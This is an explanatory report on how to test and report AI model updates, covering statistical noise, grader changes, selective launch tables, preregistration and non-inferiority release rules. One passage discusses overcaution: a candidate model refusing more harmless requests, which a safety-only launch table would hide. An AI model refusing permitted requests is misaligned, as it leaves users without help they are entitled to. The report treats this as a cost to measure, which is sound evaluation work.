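They then tested compressed versions of the model, which take fewer resources to run. One flipped 8.7% of the answers with almost no change in accuracy. Another flipped 9.0% and lost 0.79 points of accuracy, about four times the standard error, so the loss was almost certainly real. A developer that ignored every loss under 1 point would have missed it.

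Llama 2 missed 10.27% of HellaSwag items that Llama 1 had answered correctly, far more than the combined share of answers that flipped in either direction in these reruns. The reruns used different models and questions, but rounding errors are unlikely to explain most of the Llama flips.

Arnob tested a similar Llama model at a higher temperature on 150 school mathematics problems. Ten identical runs scored between 81.3% and 86.0%. A rule that treated any gap of 3 points as a regression would have raised a false alarm in 10 of the 45 possible comparisons, while a paired test raised none. But the paired test avoided false alarms partly because it was insensitive. With one run of 150 problems, it could reliably detect only changes of about 8 points or more, so it would usually have missed a real loss of 5 points. Arnob estimates that with 500 problems and ten runs, it could detect a change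 of 1.4 points.

Ten runs on one day can't measure changes that happen over months, such as the possible server changes between Toloka's tests of GPT-5.5 and Sol. Rerunning part of the test on GPT-5.5 alongside Sol's would have shown whether the older model's score had also changed.

### False alarms across many measures

Luck produces apparent losses as well as gains. Suppose a company checks 20 independent measures, none of which has changed, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a loss. The chance of at least one false alarm is

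1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

A developer that tests widely and publishes everything will often have to explain apparent regressions that are only noise, which is a fair reason to be wary of publishing every result without error bars.

The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, which brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%. But a loss then has to exceed 2.8 standard errors to count, up from 1.6. If the standard error is 2 points, the company will miss a real 5-point loss more than half the time.

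False-discovery control is a compromise. It limits the expected share of reported changes that are false and accepts that a few will be. In the usual method, named after Benjamini and Hochberg, the tester calculates a p-value for each measure, the probability of a result at least that extreme if nothing had changed. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with its rank. With 20 measures, the first limit is 5% ÷ 20, the second is twice that, and so on. Here are five invented p-values, with the other 15 all above 5%:

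| Rank | p-value | Limit | Reported as a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.25% | Yes |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.50% | Yes |
| 3 | 0.6% | 0.75% | Yes |
| 4 | 1.2% | 1.00% | No |
| 5 | 3.0% | 1.25% | No |

The tester finds the last measure within its limit, then reports that measure and every one ranked before it. The tester would report all five changes without correction, but only the first with the stricter correction.

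A developer could abuse either correction by adding measures that nobody cares about. If only one measure has changed and its p-value is 0.1%, the loss counts as a regression when 20 measures are tested. When 100 are tested, the first limit falls to 0.05%, and the same loss no longer counts. The tester has to decide which measures belong together before seeing the results.

Pooling all benchmarks into one test avoids the problem of multiple tests, but it can hide a loss in one area. For one compressed Llama model, Kübler and colleagues found an overall loss of 0.11 points, well within noise. But their test of whether the largest drop on any one benchmark was bigger than chance would produce gave a p-value of 1.4%. They recommend running both tests and a third that combines the p-values from each benchmark, then flagging the model if any of the three finds a loss. They say this can raise the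 false-alarm rate to as much as 15%.

### When the grader changes too

Testers also replace their AI graders with newer versions, which can change scores even when model quality hasn't changed. Suppose the old grader gave a model 70% last year, and the new grader would give the same answers 74%. If the new grader scores an equally good updated model, and testers compare that score with last year's 70%, the updated model will appear to have gained 4 points. A stricter new grader could make it appear to have regressed.

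In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) measured the effect of changing only the grader. They had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals, whose flaws reviewers had already verified.

| Grader update | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Gap between sound and flawed proposals, old → new | Share of the top 30% that changed |
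|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | +0.33 (more lenient) | 1.88 → 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | −0.11 (not clearly different from zero) | 1.00 → 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | +0.45 (more lenient) | 0.73 → 0.24 | 59% |

The new Qwen and Gemma graders were much better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones, so replacing the old graders was reasonable. But the new graders' scores weren't comparable with the old scores. Some of the turnover in the top 30% would also occur if the same grader scored everything twice.

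The new Mistral grader gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote specific comments about each one. Its average score doesn't show this failure. On a separate set of code reviews, it could still tell good work from bad. Testers therefore need to recheck a grader that works for one task before using it for another.

The Gemma result also shows why correcting for multiple comparisons matters. On a smaller set of 48 test proposals, the new version looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter, with a p-value of about 4.5%. That is significant at the usual 5% level, but not after false-discovery control across Zhang and Yang's 11 main results. The difference also shrank on the larger set.

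A tester can avoid most of this by saving the old model's answers and having the same grader score both models. That cancels a uniform shift in strictness, but not a grader's preference for the writing of a related model. If only the old scores were saved, adjusting them is risky. Zhang and Yang found that a single adjustment corrected the average but removed less than 8% of the disagreement about individual proposals.

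Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 trial gradings on examples from the same field before replacing a grader. If the new grader gives nearly every example the same score, the tester should not use it. If the ranking of the examples changes by more than the grader's usual inconsistency, the tester should rescore everything. If only the general level of the scores moves, an adjustment is enough. The procedure worked on two later pairs of graders, but this is only modest confirmation because Zhang and Yang set the exact thresholds after seeing some of their data.

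### Is a small drop only noise?

An apparent regression may well be noise, and rejecting a candidate over a single 2-point loss with a standard error of 2 points would be unreasonable. But a 2-point gain with the same standard error is equally weak evidence of improvement. In *SPRING-5* (2026), a benchmark for improving the documentation that AI agents use, one in eight comparisons between identical documents counted as a win. *Beyond Leaderboards* describes a test that showed a gain of 23.3 points in one run and a loss of 9.3 points in another with nominally the same settings.

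Dismissing small losses as noise, but not small gains, makes an unchanged model look better. Suppose the old and new models are equally good on 20 benchmarks, and each measured difference has a standard error of 2 points. A developer that reports every gain but only losses of at least 3 points will report about ten gains and one loss. If it applied the 3-point limit to gains as well, it would report about one of each.

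Artificial Analysis found a 4-point loss for Astra on DeepSWE, while OpenAI's own table shows a 1.4-point gain. OpenAI could reasonably attribute the loss to a different harness or bad luck, but if those can shift a score by 4 points, the 1.4-point gain is no evidence of improvement either.

A developer that believes a loss is noise can check by rerunning both models, as long as it also reruns the tests that showed gains. The statistics aren't an obstacle, since the software library described in *evalci* (2026) does these calculations with methods that are all decades old.

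Failing to find a significant loss doesn't prove there is none. If the 1,000-item example had gone the other way, with 80 items gained and 100 lost, the interval would run from −4.6 to +0.6 points. The developer could truthfully say that the loss was not statistically significant, but the true loss could still be more than 4 points. To show that any loss is tolerably small, the developer needs a different test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculates that the number of items this test requires depends on how often the two models disagree.

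## What would a complete report on a model update contain?

Customers can check whether a loss is noise only if the developer reports it. A complete report would include the tests that went badly, the settings behind each score, and the answers that went from right to wrong, so that customers could judge the update for their own work.

### One update, reported twice

The example below is invented. A developer wants to replace its current model, and its launch page shows four benchmarks of 1,000 items each.

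| Launch table (invented) | Incumbent | Candidate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 61.0% | 68.0% | +7.0 |
| Mathematics | 74.0% | 81.0% | +7.0 |
| Science questions | 82.0% | 84.0% | +2.0 |
| Customer service | 75.0% | 78.0% | +3.0 |

Every number is accurate, but the developer printed the candidate's best score from three effort levels next to the incumbent's score at medium effort, and left out a fifth benchmark.

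The complete table for the same update shows results for both models at medium effort. Each model answers every item five times, and an item counts as right if at least three answers are right. "Better" and "worse" give the number of items on which the candidate improved and regressed, respectively. Changes are in percentage points unless marked otherwise, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Complete table (invented) | Incumbent | Candidate | Better | Worse | Change |
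|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 61.0% | 65.0% | 95 | 55 | +4.0 (+1.6 to +6.4) |
| Mathematics | 74.0% | 78.0% | 80 | 40 | +4.0 (+1.9 to +6.1) |
| Science questions | 82.0% | 82.5% | 50 | 45 | +0.5 (−1.4 to +2.4) |
| Customer service, all 1,000 items | 75.0% | 77.0% | 80 | 60 | +2.0 (−0.3 to +4.3) |
| Customer service, the 200 items in Spanish | 75.0% | 67.0% | 8 | 24 | −8.0 (−13.4 to −2.6) |
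| Long documents | 70.0% | 66.5% | 60 | 95 | −3.5 (−5.9 to −1.1) |
| Harmful requests the model helped with | 2.0% | 1.4% | 12 | 6 | −0.6 (−1.4 to +0.2) |
| Harmless requests the model refused | 3.0% | 5.2% | 12 | 34 | +2.2 (+0.9 to +3.5) |
| Cost per task | $0.20 | $0.26 | – | – | +30% |
| Typical time per answer | 9 seconds | 12 seconds | – | – | +33% |

In the notes, the developer adds that it deposited its list of tests on 3 March and started testing on 10 March. It tested four variants of the candidate, chose one using a separate set of questions, and released exactly that version. It dropped a planned test of legal drafting because the AI grader gave nearly every answer the same score. On 2 April it found a mistake in the mathematics answer key and corrected the incumbent's score from 74.5% to 74.0% and the candidate's from 79.0% to 78.0%.

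A company that uses the model for coding should probably still switch, if the gain is worth 30% more per task. A company with mostly Spanish-speaking customers should keep its current version for now. It would have expected a gain of 3 points based on the launch table.

### A list of tests fixed before the results

The complete table has a row for long documents because the developer had committed to that test by registering it. Registration means depositing a dated test plan where others can later check it, before any results exist. The plan names the benchmarks, slices, settings, scoring rules and number of runs. The developer then reports the result of every listed test or explains why it's missing. If it ran 20 listed tests and five gave favorable results, it still has to account for the other 15.

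In their study of GPT updates, Xu and Wu set the rule for choosing benchmarks and drew the sample of questions before the main data collection. They used the strict IFBench score as their primary score. A developer who chose a score after seeing the results could have reported only the loose score, which hardly fell for Sol.

Leech and colleagues think evaluations are easier to register than model design, which is more chaotic. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol for registering evaluations, but so far there is little sign that anyone does so. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gathered 101,955 published results into one database, and none of its 635 benchmarks had a link to a registered plan. The database collects most of its information automatically, so it could have missed some plans, but probably not many.

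The date on a plan is also weaker evidence in AI than in medicine that the plan came before the results. A drug trial takes months or years to recruit patients and leaves records, while a developer can run a benchmark overnight, look at the score and register the plan the next morning. Even an honest developer has tested earlier builds throughout training, so it knows roughly where the candidate is weak when it writes the list.

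One remedy is to require the developer to repeat every test it reported for the existing model, or give a reason for dropping it. OpenAI would then have to explain why any benchmark it used to promote Sol was missing from its results for Astra. Another is to include questions the developer has never had access to. The NIST programme with blind test data could supply some, but participation is voluntary, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the first phase will accept only a limited number of outside models.

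A plan can name a test without revealing its questions, which developers have good reason to keep private because published questions leak into training data. If even the names are sensitive, the developer can publish a hash, a short string of characters computed from the plan's file. Changing one word of the plan changes the hash, so when the developer releases the plan later, anyone can confirm that it's the original. *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a proposal seeking funding for a tool of this kind, concedes that adoption is close to zero. A developer could also deposit ten different plans and reveal only the one that suited the results, so a registry would have to show how many plans each developer had deposited and require the developer to release them all.

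*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends keeping a large proportion of test questions private. Keeping only a few private isn't enough, because a developer can use the public ones to generate similar questions for training. ISED suggests that impartial outside bodies keep the private questions and compare scores on them with scores on the public ones. A model that does much better on the public questions was probably trained on them.

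The other common objection is that nobody can list every useful test in advance. OpenAI's testers felt that something was off about the GPT-4o update, and no plan would have included the prompts needed to find out what. Under registration, the developer can still run unplanned tests on both models and report them separately as exploratory. If one shows an unexpected gain, the developer should repeat the test on fresh questions before advertising the gain. It should check an unexpected loss the same way, but tell customers about a serious one in the meantime.

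*Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* makes a stronger version of this complaint. It argues that having to choose the type of model in advance can be needlessly restrictive, since the best choice often becomes clear only during the work. That matters less for an update, because the candidate model already exists by the time of the final tests, and the developer only has to decide in advance how to judge it.

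### What medical trials show about registration

Medicine has registered trials on a large scale since about 2000, so it offers some evidence on whether registration changes what gets reported. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute between 1970 and 2012. Each trial cost more than $500,000 a year and had heart disease, the risk of heart disease, or death as its main outcome.

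| Published | Trials | Significant benefit on the main outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 30 | 17 (57%) |
| 2000 or later | 25 | 2 (8%) |

All of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were. The obvious explanation is that researchers used to measure many outcomes and present a successful one as the main outcome, and that registration stopped them. This fits well with the fact that in 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some other cardiovascular outcome. If those researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, about half of the later trials could have looked successful, which is close to the earlier rate.

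But the comparison can't prove that registration caused the drop, because other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an added benefit, and researchers may have tested the most promising treatments first. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out two other explanations by showing that the share of trials that used a placebo hadn't changed and that industry funding wasn't related to the results. They couldn't compare registered and unregistered trials from the same years, because their sample had no such pairs.

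The COMPare project tested whether researchers stick to their registered plans. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over about six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes in each article with those in the trial's protocol, or in its registry entry if they couldn't get a protocol from before the trial began. On average, each article correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 5.4 outcomes without saying they were new.

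The team sent the journals a correction letter for 58 of the 67 trials (87%). The journals published 23 of them, after a median delay of 99 days. Editors at one journal, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, objected that the checks were too mechanical and that researchers can have good reasons for changing an outcome. That's true, but COMPare accepted changes that the researchers had declared.

These journals had all endorsed reporting guidelines that require authors to declare such changes, but most of the articles still failed the check. So a registry of AI test plans would probably achieve little unless someone routinely compared the plans with the launch reports. Still, COMPare needed the plans to check the articles, and readers of an AI launch table currently have no such plans.

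### The released version, the same settings and every variant

A complete report identifies the exact version of the model behind each score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, has the most detailed rule for this. It requires a developer to state whether it tested the version it released. To get full marks, a developer that tested only another version must also estimate how much the two differ in ability. Applied to Llama 4, this rule would have exposed the difference between the version Meta entered in the Arena and the one it released to the public.

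The two models in the comparison also need the same test conditions, though what that means isn't always obvious. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the NAAIMES guidance), distinguishes scoring from prompting. Testers should always score both models by the same criteria with the same grader, but whether they should use the same prompt depends on the purpose.

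It makes sense to report results with the same prompt for both models and with a prompt tuned for each. The same-prompt results show what happens to a customer that changes only the model's name in its software, and the tuned results show how much of a loss the customer could recover. Leech and colleagues point out that the tuning has to be about equally thorough for both models, which is difficult to define. A simple approach is to give both models the same number of tuning attempts and report that number.

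Alternating between the models during the test also helps, in case the servers change partway through. Xu and Wu ran GPT-5.4 first, then GPT-5.5, then Sol, over two weeks, so the servers could have changed between models.

The report gives the number of variants and runs. In the invented example, the developer used one set of questions to choose among four variants and another to measure the winner, so a lucky choice doesn't inflate the published score. NAAIMES recommends that testers document every revision they make while refining a test, including what they changed, why, and how the results changed. With this record, if a developer tried six prompts before settling on one, a reader could see the results for the other five.

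Ghosh and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results in their database lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the maximum length of an answer. In 180 cases, they had results from both the developer and an outsider for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders had supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers had supplied none. Some of these gaps are harmless. For example, the three GPT models that Xu and Wu tested don't let users set a temperature. But the maximum length can change a score a lot, as the limit on turns did for Sol on ExploitBench.

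Academic studies that use language models can also be hard to reproduce. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to repeat 18 published studies that used OpenAI's models and had shared their materials. Only five had shared enough to be rerun, and none of the five reruns fully reproduced the original results.

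Developers may reply that some of these details are trade secrets. A harness can be worth a lot of money, and the name of an unreleased variant can reveal a product plan. McCaslin and colleagues offer a workable solution for details that really are sensitive, which is to leave them out of the public report but show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, that confirms in the report that it has seen them. Readers then have to trust that body, so it should disclose its ties to the developer, as ISED advises evaluators to do.

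The objection is much weaker for the facts that matter most. A developer gives away very little by disclosing that it tested ten variants, used a high effort setting or ran the benchmark three times. Keeping these facts secret mainly prevents readers from working out how much of the gain is luck.

### Losses, safety and cost

The columns for better and worse items show losses that an average could hide. The developer can publish these counts for a private benchmark without revealing any questions. It can also publish the result for each question under a code number, which lets outsiders recalculate the intervals. Customers will learn more if they can see some of the questions that the candidate now gets wrong. STREAM has a similar rule for its own field, under which the developer shows at least one question and answer from each test and, for full marks, states whether they are typical.

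Slices do the same for groups of users. The developer has to list them in advance, because otherwise it could hide a bad slice by merging it with a good one. In the invented example, the candidate improved by 4.5 points on the 800 customer service items that weren't in Spanish. The overall gain of 2 points doesn't describe either those items or the Spanish ones well.

Safety results need at least two rows, one for how often the model helps with harmful requests and one for how often it refuses harmless ones. A developer can improve one at the expense of the other, since a model that refuses everything never helps with a harmful request. In the example, the candidate may have become slightly safer, but it also refuses more harmless requests. A launch page that reported only the first result would hide the increase in refusals. Cost and speed belong in the same table, measured at the same effort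 level as the scores.

Besides scores, McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report notable disagreements about what the results mean and how much time staff had to consider the results before release. If OpenAI had followed a similar rule for GPT-4o, customers would have read about the testers' doubts on the day of the update.

A report containing all this would be long. Leech and colleagues consider the argument that full reporting would solve nearly every problem in AI evaluation, but object that it depends on readers being able to make sense of the material. Supplements to papers already run to hundreds of pages, and a developer could hide a bad result deep in a document of that length.

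The usual solution is a short summary with the full data behind it. The website that Ghosh and colleagues built uses the same records for a plain-language view, which is the default, and a more technical view for researchers. Policy staff they interviewed wanted the short view because they have little time for technical details. For an update, however, the summary could easily become another launch table. The plan should fix the summary's rows in advance and reserve a few for the largest losses, whatever they turn out to be. Ten rows, as in the invented example, are enough for most readers.

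Writing the report takes less work than its length suggests. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for all of their criteria and found that many needed only a few sentences. They also supply a three-page template. Running the additional tests on the incumbent takes more work, but the developer already has the model and the test software.

### A log of corrections

Some published scores will be wrong, often because the benchmark itself has errors. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major faults, such as wrong answer keys or missing instructions, in 25.7% of them. The share was 13.2% in mathematics and 42.2% in tests of safety and alignment. When the team removed the faulty tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6%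 on Terminal-Bench 2.

The 25.7% is a rough estimate because the agent makes mistakes too. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had separately fixed 21 faults, and the agent found 14 of them. Only 58% of the faults it reported matched one of those fixes, although some of the rest were real faults the maintainers had missed.

Faulty questions matter even more for individual losses than for averages. If the answer key is wrong and the incumbent's answer matches it, a correct answer from the candidate counts as a negative flip. Outsiders can catch this error if they can see which questions the candidate lost, and the developer then has to correct both models' scores.

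A log makes such corrections visible by listing the date, the old and new scores, the reason, and the other scores that the developer rechecked at the same time. Forlini's archived copies of OpenAI's Astra table couldn't show which other scores were rechecked. *EvalCards* (2025), another proposed reporting format, would add a way to challenge a result. Developers would name the team responsible, publish deadlines for its replies and correct any error it confirmed. The EvalEval Coalition, which runs the Evaluation Cards site, already accepts error reports from anyone who supplies a source, and keeps a version history of its corrections.

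### What the current standards require

No existing standard covers everything an update report should contain. The standards were mostly written for someone who wants to understand a single model, but a customer deciding on an update has to compare the old model with the new one.

| Standard or practice | Comparison with the earlier model | Unfavourable or missing results |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM, version 1 (August 2025) | Not among its 28 criteria | Results under other test conditions, or a statement that there were none; notable disagreements |
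| NAAIMES guidance (July 2026) | Tests should allow comparison across versions | A record of each revision to a test and its effect |
| Evaluation Cards (June 2026) | Scores from many models in one database | Flags for missing details about published scores |
| OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Sol's results on a number of safety tests | Some regressions, which OpenAI selected |

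McCaslin and colleagues had a good reason to leave out the earlier model. They care whether a model is dangerous, and one that is no more dangerous than its predecessor may still be too dangerous. They also come closest to requiring registration. A developer has to state what results would have changed its conclusion, and for full marks it also has to state whether it registered this beforehand, publicly or with a credible outsider. It can still get that mark by admitting that it didn't, because STREAM grades how clearly the developer reports, not how good the tests are.

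The NAAIMES guidance builds on a document that NIST issued as an initial public draft, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026. NAAIMES still linked to the draft in July. According to the PRML proposal, the draft compares writing down criteria in advance to scientific preregistration. The guidance and the draft are both voluntary. The NAAIMES guidance is also meant for outside evaluators and does not cover how to interpret results, so a developer could follow it carefully on every test it ran and still publish only the favorable results.

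Evaluation Cards has a similar limit. The site can show that a published score lacks a temperature setting, but it doesn't include tests whose results the company never published. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) assesses how open developers are, including whether they keep a change-log and explain how they number their versions. A change-log is useful, but a developer can list improvements in it and leave out regressions.

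OpenAI's recent system cards contain more about regressions than these standards would require. The cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both compare the new model with its predecessor and report that it got worse in some respects. Almost all of this information concerns safety, however, so customers still have to rely on the launch table for capability. OpenAI also decides which tests to include, and it left out the number of items in Astra's hallucination benchmark, which STREAM would require for a test in its own field.

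## Which results should stop an update, and how are they fixed in advance?

Even a complete report doesn't settle whether to release an update. In the invented update, the candidate gained 4 points on coding and lost 8 on customer service in Spanish. Two managers could agree on these results but disagree about how large a loss is tolerable. One could release the candidate because most customers write in English, and the other could hold it back until the Spanish results recover.

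A developer that waits for the results before deciding which ones should stop an update will usually find a loss tolerable. By then it has paid for the training, may have set a launch date, and knows which loss it has to excuse. It could say that the 3.5-point loss on long documents is a quirk of the test, is rare in practice, or can be fixed in the next version. Any of these might be true, but an outsider can't tell whether the developer would have accepted that reason before the test. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update knowing that its testers had doubts.

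The alternative is a pre-specified failure condition, a result written down before testing that blocks the update if it occurs.

### The parts of a failure condition

A usable condition has six parts. This one covers the Spanish requests in the invented example.

| Part | What the developer writes down before testing |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of customer service requests handled correctly, at medium effort |
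| Slice | Requests in Spanish |
| Margin | A loss of 2 points |
| Required confidence | At most a 5% chance of passing a candidate whose true loss is larger than the margin |
| Consequence | The incumbent keeps handling Spanish requests |
| Override | The head of safety, who must publish the reasons before the release |

If the developer leaves out a part of the rule, it can argue about that part later. The rule "Customer service must not get worse" doesn't specify a slice, so the overall gain of 2 points would satisfy it. It also doesn't specify a confidence level, so the developer could dismiss a loss as noise.

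The plan also has to cover missing results, because otherwise a developer could avoid a condition by skipping the test. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a small model that goes through a release gate after each round of training, where any check that wasn't measured counts as failed.

A developer can respond to a failing result without cancelling the update. It could release the candidate for coding and keep the incumbent for Spanish, if it is willing to run both. It could also hold the candidate until someone has looked at the failures.

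An override is necessary because any fixed rule will sometimes block a good update, for instance when the answer key turns out to be wrong. The person who can override the rule shouldn't be the one who has to meet the launch date. Publishing the failed result and the reasons for the override lets customers judge the exception. If exceptions become routine, customers will know that the conditions mean little. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) would have companies document how they evaluate each model update and why they accept it or roll it back. That record could include overrides.

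Customers can also set their own conditions. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses a model to write database software. The company might require that more than 95% of the database code pass its tests, that all structured output have the right format, and that no code contain a security fault. If the new model fails any of these conditions, the company reviews the update before adopting it.

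How strict a requirement of 100% or 0% is depends heavily on the number of tests. A model that gets the format right 99.5% of the time has a 61% chance of making no mistakes on 100 prompts. In a small trial, Chishti and colleagues saw Claude Sonnet 4 write a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspected an unannounced change on Anthropic's servers, but ordinary randomness could have produced the same result.

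### No worse on any measure, better on at least one

A developer with several conditions needs a rule for combining them. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, propose one for medical software that its manufacturer keeps updating. An update is acceptable if both of these hold:

candidate's score ≥ incumbent's score − margin, on every measure

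candidate's score > incumbent's score, on at least one measure

Statisticians call the margin in this rule a non-inferiority margin. It is the largest loss the developer will tolerate on a measure. The developer declares it before testing and can set a different margin for each measure.

Feng and colleagues discuss a product that looks for blocked blood vessels in brain scans. It caught 87% of the blockages and correctly cleared 89% of the scans without one. Suppose an update catches 91% and clears 86%. It gains 4 points on the first measure and loses 3 on the second, so it passes with a margin of 5 points on each measure but fails with a margin of 2.

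The manufacturer might be able to produce that result without improving the program. If the program raises an alarm on weaker evidence, it catches more blockages but also flags more healthy people. A wide margin would let the manufacturer present this as progress. Feng and colleagues suggest choosing margins that favour programs better at distinguishing people with blockages from healthy people. AI developers face the same problem with refusals.

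A margin of zero would block most sound updates, because even a candidate as good as the current model would have to look clearly better on every measure. With a 5% error rate, it would do so by chance on any one measure only 5% of the time.

Spotify uses a similar rule for changes to its app, which it first tests on some users. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) explain in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* that a change must improve at least one measure it was meant to improve and keep every "guardrail" measure within its margin. For a change meant to get people to play more music, podcast listening might be a guardrail.

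Spotify also blocks a change if any measure gets significantly worse, even if the loss is within that measure's margin. Suppose accuracy on long documents falls by 1.0 point, with a standard error of 0.3 points and a margin of 2 points. The loss is almost certainly real but smaller than the margin. Feng and colleagues' rule would allow the update if something else improved, while Spotify's would probably block it. Spotify's rule makes sense for a developer that wants to investigate every real loss, but with enough data it would block updates over losses too small to matter.

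Schultzberg and colleagues prove that a developer needs stronger evidence of a gain when it has more measures to choose from, because each measure is another chance for a lucky result. They also prove that the developer doesn't have to raise the standard for each guardrail, because a bad candidate must pass all of them.

### Weighted totals and safety floors

With a weighted total, gains on some benchmarks can offset losses on others. If the five capability benchmarks in the invented example count equally, the candidate's total rises by 1.4 points and the update passes. Under Feng and colleagues' rule with a 2-point margin, the same update fails because of its results on long documents and Spanish.

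A weighted total is better for a customer that knows its mix of work and can tolerate the losses. But a developer with many kinds of customers can't choose one set of weights that suits them all. Schultzberg and colleagues say that a good combined score usually takes long research and broad agreement inside a company, and that even then a single score may not cover a diverse business.

*LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) combines task success, policy compliance, support from sources, retrieval quality, cost and speed in one score. The weights are fixed and published in the code, so nobody can adjust them after seeing the results. One set, meant for cautious users, gives policy compliance a weight of 25% and task success 15%, so a 20-point rise in task success still cancels a 12-point fall in compliance.

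For this reason, Maiorano also treats policy compliance as a hard limit. A system that violates the policies can't pass, however high its total score. In a test on two sets of support tickets, Maiorano removed key safety instructions from the system. Compliance fell by 97 and 93 points, and the gate rejected both versions. This shows that the limit works mechanically, but almost any rule would catch drops that large.

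When a result is missing, the formula for the total divides by the weights of the remaining results, so leaving out a system's worst result raises its total. Maiorano reports the missing results next to the score, but people who are given only the total won't see that warning.

An absolute floor is a minimum score that every candidate must reach, whatever the incumbent scored. Safety measures need floors because a margin only compares the candidate with the incumbent. If the incumbent helps with 10% of harmful requests, a candidate that helps with 11% is within a 2-point margin, though both rates may be unacceptable.

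A floor by itself allows large regressions. Suppose the floor is refusing 97% of harmful requests, the incumbent refuses 99.8%, and the candidate refuses 97.2%. The candidate passes, even though it helps with 14 times as many harmful requests. For safety, a candidate should therefore have to meet both a floor and a margin that limits how far it can fall below the incumbent.

### How strong must the evidence be?

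A margin applies to the true change, but a test gives only an estimate. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare three ways to decide from the estimate and its standard error:

- Point estimate: release if the measured change is within the margin.
- No detected harm: release unless the test shows with 95% confidence that the loss exceeds the margin.
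- Shown non-inferiority: release only if the test shows with 95% confidence that any loss is smaller than the margin.

"We found no significant regression" applies the no-detected-harm rule with a margin of zero. It sounds like shown non-inferiority, but the two rules can lead to opposite decisions.

In the paper's example, the candidate's true change is −0.20, a loss of 20 points. That loss exceeds the margin of 0.05, so the candidate is clearly unacceptable, but the test is noisy, with a standard error of 0.10. For one-sided 95% confidence, the developer multiplies the standard error by 1.645, which gives 0.1645.

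Under the no-detected-harm rule, the developer releases the model if the measured change is at least −0.05 − 0.1645 = −0.2145. The true change of −0.20 is above this threshold, so the developer releases the model with probability 0.558. Under shown non-inferiority, the measured change must be at least −0.05 + 0.1645 = +0.1145. It would have to exceed the true change by more than three standard errors, which happens with probability 0.00083.

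The same calculation with other standard errors shows what happens when the developer runs a larger or smaller test:

| Rule | Chance of release, standard error 0.05 | Standard error 0.10 | Standard error 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.1% | 6.7% | 22.7% |
| No detected harm | 8.8% | 55.8% | 81.5% |
| Shown non-inferiority | under 0.001% | 0.083% | 0.83% |

Under the no-detected-harm rule, a developer can raise this bad model's chance of release from 9% to 82% by testing it less. Requiring the developer to show non-inferiority removes that incentive, because less testing makes the results noisier and non-inferiority harder to show.

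The rules also disagree about the invented update. All of these tests have a 2-point margin, and the bounds are for one-sided 95% confidence.

| Measure | Measured change | Lower bound | Upper bound | Point estimate | No detected harm | Shown non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | +4.0 | +2.0 | +6.0 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Science questions | +0.5 | −1.1 | +2.1 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
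| Long documents | −3.5 | −5.5 | −1.5 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Customer service in Spanish | −8.0 | −12.6 | −3.4 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The loss on long documents passes the no-detected-harm rule because the true loss could be as small as 1.5 points, but it could equally be 5.5 points. The developer should have to rule out the larger figure when a loss would be expensive or hard to undo.

The point-estimate rule is a reasonable compromise for minor measures because it is simple and needs no statistical test. *The Frontier Must Grow* uses it to protect old skills by barring a new release from scoring more than 5 points lower on any test set from an earlier release. It applies a stricter rule to improvements, which must be statistically significant.

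### Slices and falling back to the incumbent

Having many slices makes the no-detected-harm rule even weaker. Zhang and colleagues simulated updates with up to 32 slices of 512 test items each, repeating each simulation 20,000 times. One slice had a true loss of 2.2 points, just over the 2-point margin, while all the other slices gained 8 points.

| Rule | Bad update released, 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
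|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Shown non-inferiority | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

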